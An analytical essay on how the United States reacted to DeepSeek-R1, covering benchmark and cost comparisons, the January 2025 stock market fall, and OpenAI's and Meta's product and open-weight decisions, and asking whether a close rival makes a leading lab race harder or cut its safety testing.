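# How the United States reacted to DeepSeek-R1, and whether a close follower makes a leader race harder

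## What DeepSeek released and how close it came

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, China, released the artificial intelligence model DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025. The model answers questions in text, solves mathematics problems and writes computer code. On several standard tests it scored about as well as o1, then the leading model of the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and politicians and executives in the United States began to argue about what such a close Chinese competitor meant for the country.

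The episode matters for AI safety because a leader may behave differently when a rival gets close. It might release models sooner and spend less time checking them for dangers, or it might find it has less reason to hurry. Here the leader is the United States and its top labs, and the follower is China and its labs. The gap is how far behind the follower is, measured in months between comparable models or in points on a test.

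### The models and how DeepSeek trained them

R1 is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It stores what it learns in numbers called parameters, or weights, and R1 has 671 billion of them. R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the weights, run them, change them and build products on them, and DeepSeek cannot take them back. OpenAI keeps the weights of o1 on its own servers and sells access to the model. Both were frontier models, the term for the most capable models at a given time.

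Both are also reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. This helps most in mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on September 12, 2024.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released on December 26, 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company took the base version of V3 and applied reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results without showing it how to reach them. A program checked the model's answers by comparing its mathematics solutions with known ones and running its code against tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right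 answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right attempts.

This method alone raised the score of an early version, called R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek added further rounds of training, partly on examples that people had edited and checked.

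DeepSeek had already put a preview of R1 online in November 2024, according to the business news site Verdict. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rated that preview comparable to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. Around the time of R1's release, three other Chinese labs announced models that they said could match o1, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. Western media still took nearly a week to notice R1, as the policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich (2025) recalled in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*. On Monday, January 27, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17 percent.

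### R1's scores beside o1's

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The paper by Guo and colleagues gives scores for both models on ten benchmarks, standard sets of test questions:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest tasks | 65.9 | 63.4 |
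| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| DROP | Reading and reasoning over passages | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | Programming against human contestants | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Edits to code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

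R1 and o1 each lead on five benchmarks. R1 never leads by more than 2.5 points, while o1 is ahead by 4 points in science, 8 in code editing and 17 on obscure facts. "On par" is a fair description of R1's results in mathematics and contest programming, which DeepSeek's training targeted, but it is generous for the results as a whole. Differences of a point or less mean little, because DeepSeek used OpenAI's published scores for o1 instead of running the model itself. OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China.

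Ordinary users rated R1 as highly as the leading models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On January 24, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

### The "under $6 million" figure

Much of the alarm came from the idea that DeepSeek had matched o1 for less than $6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before the panic, and it is the cost of V3, not R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls, which ban or require a license for the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

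DeepSeek stated explicitly that this sum excludes earlier research and trial runs. The sum is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the machines for one run, so it also excludes salaries and what the company paid for its own machines. Goodrich pointed out that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021 and had experimented on a large supercomputer for years. He cited outside estimates closer to $100 million for engineering and other accumulated costs.

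Guo and colleagues later put the cost of R1's own training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price, in the expanded version of their paper. That covers only the step from V3 to R1, so the two final runs together cost just under $5.9 million. The total again excludes preparatory experiments, which used a smaller model and older A100 chips. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper on September 17, 2025, as Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

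Within these limits, the V3 figure holds up. The general cost formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's size and amount of training data, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap, but it needed about as much computing as the known relation between model size, data and computing would predict.

V3's final training run can fairly be compared with another model's final run. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from July 2024, took 30.84 million hours on the stronger H100 chip, eleven times as many as V3, for comparable or worse results. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison with o1, because its training computation is listed as unknown by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Customers could compare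 prices, though. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (word fragments) of o1's output, as VentureBeat reported, about 27 times the $2.19 that DeepSeek charged for R1's. Prices also reflect profit margins and strategy, so the ratio doesn't measure the difference in running costs.

### Why "how close" has several answers

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and only 34 days after OpenAI opened the full o1 to developers. Anyone who accepted the claim that R1 was "on par with o1" could conclude that China was about five weeks behind.

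Later independent measurements are less flattering to R1. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. It places the models of that winter as follows:

| Model | Lab | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 |
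| V3 | DeepSeek | December 26, 2024 | 133.1 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | January 31, 2025 | 141.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 147.1 |

R1 scores 4 points above o1-preview and 3 below o1. At 14 points a year, 3 points is about two and a half months, but this is a rough estimate because the scores have a margin of error of about two points either way. The table also helps explain the shock. When V3 came out, DeepSeek's best released model was almost 10 points behind o1, or eight months at the same rate. R1 reduced the gap to 3 points 25 days later.

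The gap is longer if measured to the date a Chinese model passed o1. In Epoch AI's data, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen series did so on July 25, 2025, seven months after o1. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. By its count, open-weight models from any country have been somewhat closer to the best closed models, trailing by three months on average, and by four since January 2026.

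Both labs were also further along than their releases showed, and outsiders could not tell by how much. OpenAI had announced o3 on December 20, 2024, a month before R1, but did not release it until April. The gap between R1 and o3 in January was more than 7 points, or about six months. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also describes using an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning, so some form of R1 existed before the end of December.

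There is some doubt about how much of DeepSeek's progress was its own. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected it of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek told the referees of the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which V3 may have learned from unintentionally. This matters because a follower that learns from the leader's outputs can come close quickly and still have no way to overtake it.

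Americans who reacted in January 2025 had few of these numbers. They had DeepSeek's own test results, the Chatbot Arena ranking, a very low price and a cost figure that many misread. They had also greatly overestimated their lead beforehand. Goodrich said in February that American companies had believed they were two years ahead, and that the lead now looked more like three to six months, a range that fits the later measurements well. People acted on their belief about the gap, which had changed much more than the gap had.

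### Two expectations, and how to tell them apart

One expectation is that a close follower puts more pressure on the leader. If the rival is only months behind, each week of safety testing uses up a larger share of the lead.

A close follower might instead make the race less intense. If others can match a new model within months, being first is worth less, so the leader loses less by taking its time.

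Both ideas appear in *DeepSeek* (2025), a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CFR's president, Michael Froman, reported that many people that week were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" that should spur new investment to secure America's lead. Michael Horowitz, a fellow there, argued that the advantages of moving first "may be limited" for this generation of models. He did not conclude that anyone would slow down, and a limited advantage could just as well drive a company to chase the next one sooner. Formal models of races do not give a general answer either, because their results depend on what the winner gets and what each side knows.

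Four signs show which way the leader moved. The easiest to see is the timing of releases, since a lab under pressure would launch models earlier than it had planned. But labs prepare a model for months, so a launch soon after January 20 proves little unless the lab changed a plan that was on record before R1.

Safety testing matters more here. Before a release, labs check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon, and they publish the results in a system card (Google calls it a model card). A lab in a hurry can give its testers days instead of weeks, or start selling the model before publishing the card. DeepSeek did not set a demanding standard for safety testing. The safety report in the paper by Guo and colleagues uses comparison scores collected in April 2025, three months after the release. On DeepSeek's own test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time,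 against 9.0% for o1. A filter on DeepSeek's online service lowered R1's rate to 8.5%, but people who download the weights run R1 without a filter unless they build their own.

The third sign is in the labs' written safety commitments. The leading American labs have safety frameworks that set out which tests and safeguards they require before developing or releasing more dangerous models. If a lab added a clause letting it lower these requirements when a competitor has already released a similar model, that would be direct evidence of pressure.

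Positions on regulation come last because statements are easy to make and companies had reasons to dislike rules long before R1. A position counts only if a lab or politician turns against a safety rule after January 2025 and gives Chinese competition as the reason. Opposing safety rules to move faster is one way to cut corners on safety, as are shortening tests, releasing a model without the promised report, and weakening a written commitment. A leader calmed by R1 would do none of these things and might accept more testing or new rules.

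## The stock market fall of 27 January 2025

The first large American reaction to R1 came from investors. Their reaction matters for the race because the leading labs need enormous sums for chips and data centers. If investors had decided that a lead over China was no longer worth funding, the labs would have had to slow down.

### Which shares fell

Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, closed at $118.42 on Monday, January 27, 2025, down 17% from Friday. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. Nvidia had also set the previous record, about $279 billion in September 2024. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%, and the Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies, fell 3.1%.

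Companies that build, equip or power data centers lost the most, while the large companies that develop AI models did much better. The figures below come from the Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), and Morningstar's *AI stock rout*.

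| Company | Business | Change on January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data center equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Data centers and software | −13.8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | AI models, search, cloud | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud, stake in OpenAI | −2.1% |
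| Amazon | Retail, cloud, stake in Anthropic | +0.2% |
| Meta | AI models, social media | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

### Why prices moved a week late

The main facts behind the panic on Monday, January 27 had been public for days or weeks. DeepSeek had published the cost of V3 in December and the scores of R1 on January 20, a holiday on which American markets were closed. Two days later, AI shares rose sharply because President Trump had announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest $500 billion in AI data centers.

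Attention grew over the following weekend. On Friday, January 24, the Brooklyn blogger Jeffrey Emanuel published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia. Only 35 people had read it by the next day, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, but then two well-known investors shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers on X. On Sunday, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Taboga also describes a delayed reaction, which came after download figures and outside analyses had circulated.

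Nvidia's high share price also made the stock vulnerable to bad news. The price had risen about 239% in 2023 and another 171% in 2024, and the stock traded at 56 times the company's earnings.

### The case for selling

A few very large companies buy much of Nvidia's output, and they had kept buying more chips because they expected better models to need more computing. DeepSeek reported that it had trained a comparable model for less than $6 million, a figure that covered only the final run. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that day that if a competitive model needed far fewer chips, these customers could cut their orders and would also need fewer data centers and less electricity. Emanuel went further in a passage that The Felder Report quoted, putting DeepSeek's computing cost at about 1/45th of the usual level and concluding that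 the whole industry had bought far too much computing capacity.

A small cut in expected profit growth could have been enough to lower Nvidia's share price by 17%, even if investors did not expect chip sales to fall. A share's price reflects all the profits that investors expect in the future, so small changes in expected growth have large effects. In the simplest formula, a company is worth P / (r − g), where P is next year's profit, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the yearly growth they expect in profits. If r is 8% and g is 5%, the company is worth 33 times next year's profit. If investors lower their estimate of g to 4.4%, it is worth 28 times next year's profit, or 17% less.

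Another argument was that a lead is worth less when a follower is close behind. A company two years ahead can charge high prices until others catch up. If a follower offers a similar model within months, at a fraction of the price, the leader has much less time to earn back what it spent. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) pointed out that the share prices of large technology companies assumed something close to monopoly profits, and that DeepSeek made stronger competition more likely.

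Worry about chips seems to have moved prices more than worry about American models losing their lead. If investors had mainly feared the loss of that lead, Alphabet and Meta should have been among the biggest losers, and they were not. Taboga also concludes that investors treated R1 mainly as news about the cost of producing AI. He compares R1 with Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026 that cost nearly as much to use as its American rivals. Nvidia fell by only 4.6% after K3 came out. The comparison is rough, since other news moved prices on both occasions. A larger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that depend most on having the best model, were not publicly traded in January 2025.

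Investors apparently expected R1 to shift profit from the companies that sell AI to the companies that use it. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, divided American companies by how often they had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. From January 21 to 28, companies that had mentioned it often gained about 1.2% relative to the rest, after correction for general market movements. Suppliers of AI models and hardware lost 4.6%.

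### The reply that cheaper AI means more AI

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the pessimists on the day of the crash. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on X, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons had observed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal, because they made coal power cheap enough for many new purposes. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts at Bank of America made the same argument about business software the next day.

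The paradox holds only if demand responds strongly to price. Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the chips for each answer. If people then ask for five times as many answers, chip demand falls by half, and if they ask for twenty times as many, it doubles. The Kent Clark Center questioned whether demand for AI would grow enough. Nadella also had an interest in the optimistic view, because Microsoft had just committed tens of billions of dollars to data centers.

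The optimists also pointed to reasoning models, whose long written reasoning takes a lot of computing every time someone uses them. Nvidia made this point in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made it too during Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) on January 29. He expected computing to shift from training models to running them, but he saw no reason for the total to fall. Meta serves billions of people, and a cheap training run doesn't remove the cost of running models for them.

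Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI lab DeepMind, told Bloomberg Television in February that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", according to Fortune (2025). He was speaking about a competitor, but the evidence on V3's cost supports his claim.

### What the large companies spent

If the pessimists were right, Nvidia's customers should have cut their capital spending, the money that goes into lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Three of the largest had published plans for 2025 by early February:

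| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025 | When announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | not comparable | about $80 billion on AI data centers, in the year to June 2025 | January 3, before R1 |
| Meta | $39.2 billion | $60–65 billion | the week before the crash |
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion | about $75 billion | February 4, after the crash |

Microsoft and Meta made their spending plans before the crash, so it cannot explain them. Meta announced its plan a few days after R1's release, but a company needs more than a few days to draw up a budget of that size. The crash could still have changed these plans, but Meta confirmed its figure two days later, although an analyst at the research firm Emarketer warned that DeepSeek could make its spending look "bloated, not visionary", as Fortune (2025) reported. Zuckerberg told investors that it was too early for a strong opinion on what DeepSeek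 meant for spending, but that for now he would bet on infrastructure as a major advantage.

Alphabet is the better test, because it announced its 2025 spending plan eight days after the crash. Investors had expected about $58 billion, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025). Alphabet chose $75 billion, 43% more than it had spent in 2024, and its shares fell by as much as 9% in late trading. Disappointing cloud revenue caused part of that fall, but many investors also disliked the spending, and Alphabet went ahead. It later raised the figure to between $91 billion and $93 billion, according to Value the Markets' *Alphabet Exceeds Earnings Expectations but Faces Investor Concerns Over AI Spending*.

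This does not show that R1 made Alphabet spend more. Data Center Dynamics reported that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said customers wanted more computing at the end of 2024 than the company could supply. That shortage existed before R1 and would have justified new data centers even without a Chinese competitor.

Spending grew even faster in the following year. In January 2026, analysts expected Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to spend a total of about $475 billion during 2026 (Reinicke, *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*). Within weeks that estimate looked low, because Meta forecast up to $135 billion, as Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune, and Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, for a combined total of up to $320 billion.

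### Nvidia's recovery and the "massive overreaction"

Nvidia's shares began to recover the day after the crash. By late January 2026 they were 58% above their post-crash price and about 31% above their pre-crash price. According to Taboga, the company's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called the response to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction". He was right about the demand for chips, since Nvidia's customers bought far more of them after R1 than before.

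The evidence also supports Jevons's argument, though less directly. Taboga estimates that AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, processed 0.53 trillion tokens of text a week in January 2025 and 58 trillion a week in July 2026, about 109 times as much. Falling prices probably caused part of this growth. But AI models also became able to do long tasks on their own, which takes many more tokens and would have raised demand even at constant prices.

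The investors who worried about the value of a lead had a better case than Hassabis's verdict suggests. On OpenRouter, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Almost all of that decline happened after January 2026, when Hassabis gave his verdict, so he could not have taken it into account. Close followers took a large part of the new demand there, but the total grew so fast that the four American companies' own traffic still rose nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter also attracts developers who switch models easily, and most business customers are slower to move.

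### Did investors slow the leader?

The fall in share prices took little money away from the companies building AI, because investors buy and sell existing shares among themselves. A low share price hurts a company mainly when it wants to sell new shares or borrow, and Meta did not need to do either. Its business brought in about $28 billion before capital spending in the last quarter of 2024, and it held $77.8 billion in cash and securities. Its capital spending plan for 2025 required at most about $16 billion per quarter.

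OpenAI was more exposed because it depended on outside investors. Shares in SoftBank, one of its main partners in Stargate, fell 8.3% on the day of the crash. A lasting loss of confidence could have left OpenAI short of money. Yet by January 2026 it had committed to spending more than $1 trillion on infrastructure, as Reinicke reported, and investors were asking whether it could ever pay for all of it.

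A close follower could still calm a race if the leading companies decided that being first was worth less. Zuckerberg gave no sign of thinking so. On the call where he discussed DeepSeek, he predicted that AI would soon be able to work as a software engineer, and said that whichever company built such a system first would have "a meaningful advantage" in AI research. Executives have reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors, but Meta was also committing more than $60 billion to its plans.

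Share prices cannot show whether any lab became less careful. They reflect expected profits, and Nvidia's investors earn the same from a chip whether a lab uses it to train a larger model or to test an existing one for dangers. Higher spending on data centers is just as ambiguous. The financial record does show that if Alphabet or Meta shortened its safety tests in 2025, it was not because frightened investors had left it without the money for them.

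## OpenAI's product releases after R1

On the evening of the crash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was "an impressive model" and that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He added, "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would launch some products sooner than planned. This is the clearest statement from a leading American lab that a follower had made it speed up.

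Altman's promise covered only launch dates. In the same series of posts, reprinted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*, he wrote that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its existing research plans. He also had a reason to sound energetic that day. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025), several outlets reported that week that OpenAI was negotiating an investment of tens of billions of dollars from SoftBank.

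In a Reddit question session on January 31, a user asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), he replied that OpenAI would produce better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". This may be the more important remark for safety, because a smaller lead leaves less time for testing. Altman did not say how OpenAI would use its remaining lead. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had told CNBC the day before that the company's mission was "to make sure the U.S. wins this race".

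### Did o3-mini come out early?

OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model, four days after Altman's promise. It looked like the first of the accelerated releases, and Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users* said it arrived "with a sense of urgency".

OpenAI had scheduled o3-mini before DeepSeek released R1, so the dates do not support the idea that R1 prompted its release. When OpenAI first showed o3 and o3-mini in December 2024, a month before R1, Altman said that o3-mini would come out around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after, according to Quartz. On January 17, three days before R1, he wrote that OpenAI had finalized a version of o3-mini and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks". OpenAI released it exactly two weeks later, on January 31. Shortly before the launch, BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*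 also pointed out that OpenAI was following the schedule it had set in December.

R1 cannot have shortened the outside safety testing of o3-mini either. In December, OpenAI had invited outside researchers to test its models before release, its first open invitation of this kind. On January 17, Altman thanked these researchers for work they had already done, in a post quoted in full in Windows Central's *"It's very good": Sam Altman says OpenAI will launch o3 mini*. OpenAI could still have rushed its own final checks in the last two weeks, but it had set the length of that period before R1 came out.

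### Five releases and their dates

The same comparison is possible for OpenAI's other main releases in the following months, but only for those whose dates the company had announced before R1 came out.

| Release | What it is | Promised before R1 | Came out | DeepSeek's part, according to OpenAI or reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Small reasoning model | Around the end of January | January 31, 2025 | Reporters disagreed: a hurried answer to R1, or a launch on schedule |
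| Deep research | Tool that searches the web and writes reports | No public date | February 2, 2025 | No direct statement, but it came six days after Altman promised earlier releases |
| GPT-4.5 | Large general model that does not reason in steps | No public date | February 27, 2025 | No direct statement |
| o3 | Full-size reasoning model | "Shortly after" o3-mini | April 16, 2025 | Asked about DeepSeek, Altman promised better models, but no earlier date for o3 |
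| gpt-oss | Two open-weight reasoning models | Nothing | August 5, 2025 | Altman called Chinese open models "a factor in our decision, for sure" |

OpenAI had given a date for only two of the five, and neither came early. It released o3-mini on time and o3 eleven weeks later, although it had said o3 would follow "shortly after". During the Reddit session, Altman said that o3 was more than a few weeks but less than a few months away, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. In February he canceled the separate release of o3 and planned to fold the model into GPT-5, but in April he decided to release it separately after all. If R1 had made OpenAI desperate to show its best work, o3 would have been the obvious model to release early, because it was well ahead of anything DeepSeek had.

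Deep research is the best candidate for a release that Altman moved forward after R1. *Reasoning in High Gear*, another DeepLearning.AI article, explains that OpenAI built it on o3, so paying customers could use some of o3's abilities more than two months before the model itself came out. Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, about twice the record of 13% that o3-mini had set two days earlier, according to posts by Altman that the Marketing AI Institute quoted. OpenAI also began selling the tool about three weeks before it published the system card. But OpenAI could not have built such a product in the thirteen days between R1's release and the launch of deep research. At most, R1 moved the launch forward by some days or weeks, and without a launch date announced earlier, nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

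GPT-4.5 is even less likely to have resulted from the panic, because a model of its size takes many months to train. So although Altman promised to move up releases, none of these five is a confirmed example.

### Free access and visible reasoning

R1 probably had more influence on what OpenAI gave its users. In March 2025, Altman told the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that he thought DeepSeek had become so popular mainly because it let people use a frontier model for free and showed them the model's reasoning as it worked. He thought the model's quality mattered less. People who used only the free version of ChatGPT had never seen a reasoning model before. Altman called the episode "a good wake-up call".

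After R1, OpenAI gave both free and paying users more access to its reasoning models. o3-mini was the first reasoning model it offered to free users. Altman announced this on January 23, three days after R1 and four days before the crash, so he may have been responding to a free rival or carrying out an older plan. The higher limit for paying users is better evidence of a response to R1. On January 26, Altman promised subscribers to the $20 plan 100 questions a day, and five days later OpenAI gave them 150. The limit for the previous small model had been 50. Altman also told Thompson that DeepSeek had made him "think differently about what we put in the free tier", and that free users would get GPT-5, which they did in August.

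OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning and shown users only short summaries. In early February it began showing longer summaries for o3-mini, though still not the original text. This was a concession, because detailed reasoning is useful for distillation and OpenAI was then accusing Chinese companies of distilling its models. The change suggests that OpenAI cared about more than keeping its lead over followers.

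These changes intensified competition with DeepSeek over price and features, but neither required OpenAI to test its models less. According to a summary by the newsletter The AI Corner, Altman similarly said in a February podcast from The Times that R1 was not a big research update inside OpenAI.

### The change of course on open weights

The largest change, a move toward releasing model weights, came more slowly. OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. One reason, according to Goldman (2025) in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, was that Chinese companies would use an open model to improve their own. On January 31, Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on this question, but that not all of his colleagues agreed and it was not the company's highest priority.

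In the March interview, Thompson pointed out that OpenAI had just warned the US government about companies building on DeepSeek's free models, and asked whether the solution was for OpenAI to offer free models too. "I think we should do that", Altman replied. On March 31 he said OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months, and on August 5 it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

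People disagreed about how much DeepSeek influenced OpenAI's decision to release an open model. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, told Goldman that he did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek. Many businesses, such as banks that don't want customer data to leave their premises, want to run a model on their own machines, and OpenAI had nothing to sell them. Rao also thought that OpenAI wanted to take influence away from Meta, then the best-known American maker of open models. At the launch, OpenAI described gpt-oss as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Fortune (2025) called the release "clearly a strategic response" to open-source competition and noted that OpenAI had declined to publish comparisons with Chinese models.

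Altman partly settled the dispute that month when he said that, without an American alternative, the world would mostly build on Chinese open-source models. He said this "loomed large" in the decision, although it was not the only reason. NDTV, which took the remarks from CNBC, named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as examples of these models. Kimi K2 came out in July, more than three months after OpenAI had announced its plan, so of the two only DeepSeek can have influenced the original decision. The argument also suited OpenAI politically, because its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was presenting the company as a champion of "U.S.-led democratic AI". Still, Altman's remarks in January, March and August were consistent, and OpenAI reversed a policy it had held for years, so R1 was very likely one of the main causes.

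Altman also seems to have believed that a lead in models was losing value. When Thompson asked him whether the best model or a website with a billion daily users would be worth more in five years, he chose the website. He thought most models would soon become interchangeable, except those at "the very, very leading edge". He still wanted the best research, along with the giant website and the cheapest computing infrastructure, although the view that a close follower calms a race implies that a leader with his beliefs should feel less need to hurry. However, a model is easier to give away once it is no longer the best, and OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

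### The delay for safety tests

Open weights pose a greater safety risk than a generous free tier, because users can train a downloaded model further to remove its safeguards. If pressure from China had made OpenAI careless, that carelessness would probably have shown in this release.

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice. In June 2025, Altman moved the launch from that month to later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. On July 11, he wrote on X that OpenAI had planned to release the model the following week but needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The model launched about three weeks after the date planned in July.

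OpenAI carried out demanding tests before the release. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted as an attacker and trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and that the model still stayed below the level OpenAI classifies as "High" risk. Some of this work probably took place before the delay, which was short. A skeptic might also suspect that OpenAI's real reason for the delay was to improve a model that would compare badly with Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released on the same day as Altman's second post. Still, a leader with close rivals publicly chose to wait in the market where those rivals were strongest.

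The model card also contains an argument that could make a leader less careful. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would give people dangerous biological abilities that other open models did not already provide. It concluded that on most tests at least one existing model came close to gpt-oss. The reasoning is sound for a single release, since a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already free to download. But every lab can make the same argument about the others, and it applies more often the closer the followers are. Altman had made the point bluntly to Thompson in March, saying that AI would spread everywhere and that if some model did harm, "who cares" whether it was OpenAI's or somebody else's. He added that he would still like OpenAI to be as responsible as it could be.

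### Inside Meta and Google

Meta reacted with more alarm than OpenAI. It set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek, The Information reported (summarized in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers*). Two studied how DeepSeek had lowered the cost of training and running its models, a third looked into its training data, and a fourth considered how to redesign Meta's Llama models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might beat even the next version of Llama. A spokesperson responded that Meta regularly evaluated all competing models.

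That next version, Llama 4, disappointed many developers in April. Outside researchers found that Meta had chosen its published test results to make one of the models look better than it was. Zuckerberg then demoted the head of the AI group, invested $14.3 billion in the startup Scale AI and contacted more than 45 researchers at OpenAI, with at least one offer as high as $100 million, according to *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, a New York Times report syndicated in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. DeepSeek contributed to this because it had overtaken Meta in open models, but Meta was also behind OpenAI and Google. Meta's reaction is therefore better evidence of how a company behaves when it falls behind than of how a leader behaves when a rival gets close. Some Meta executives discussed investing less in Llama and using closed models from other companies,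 just as OpenAI was moving toward open weights.

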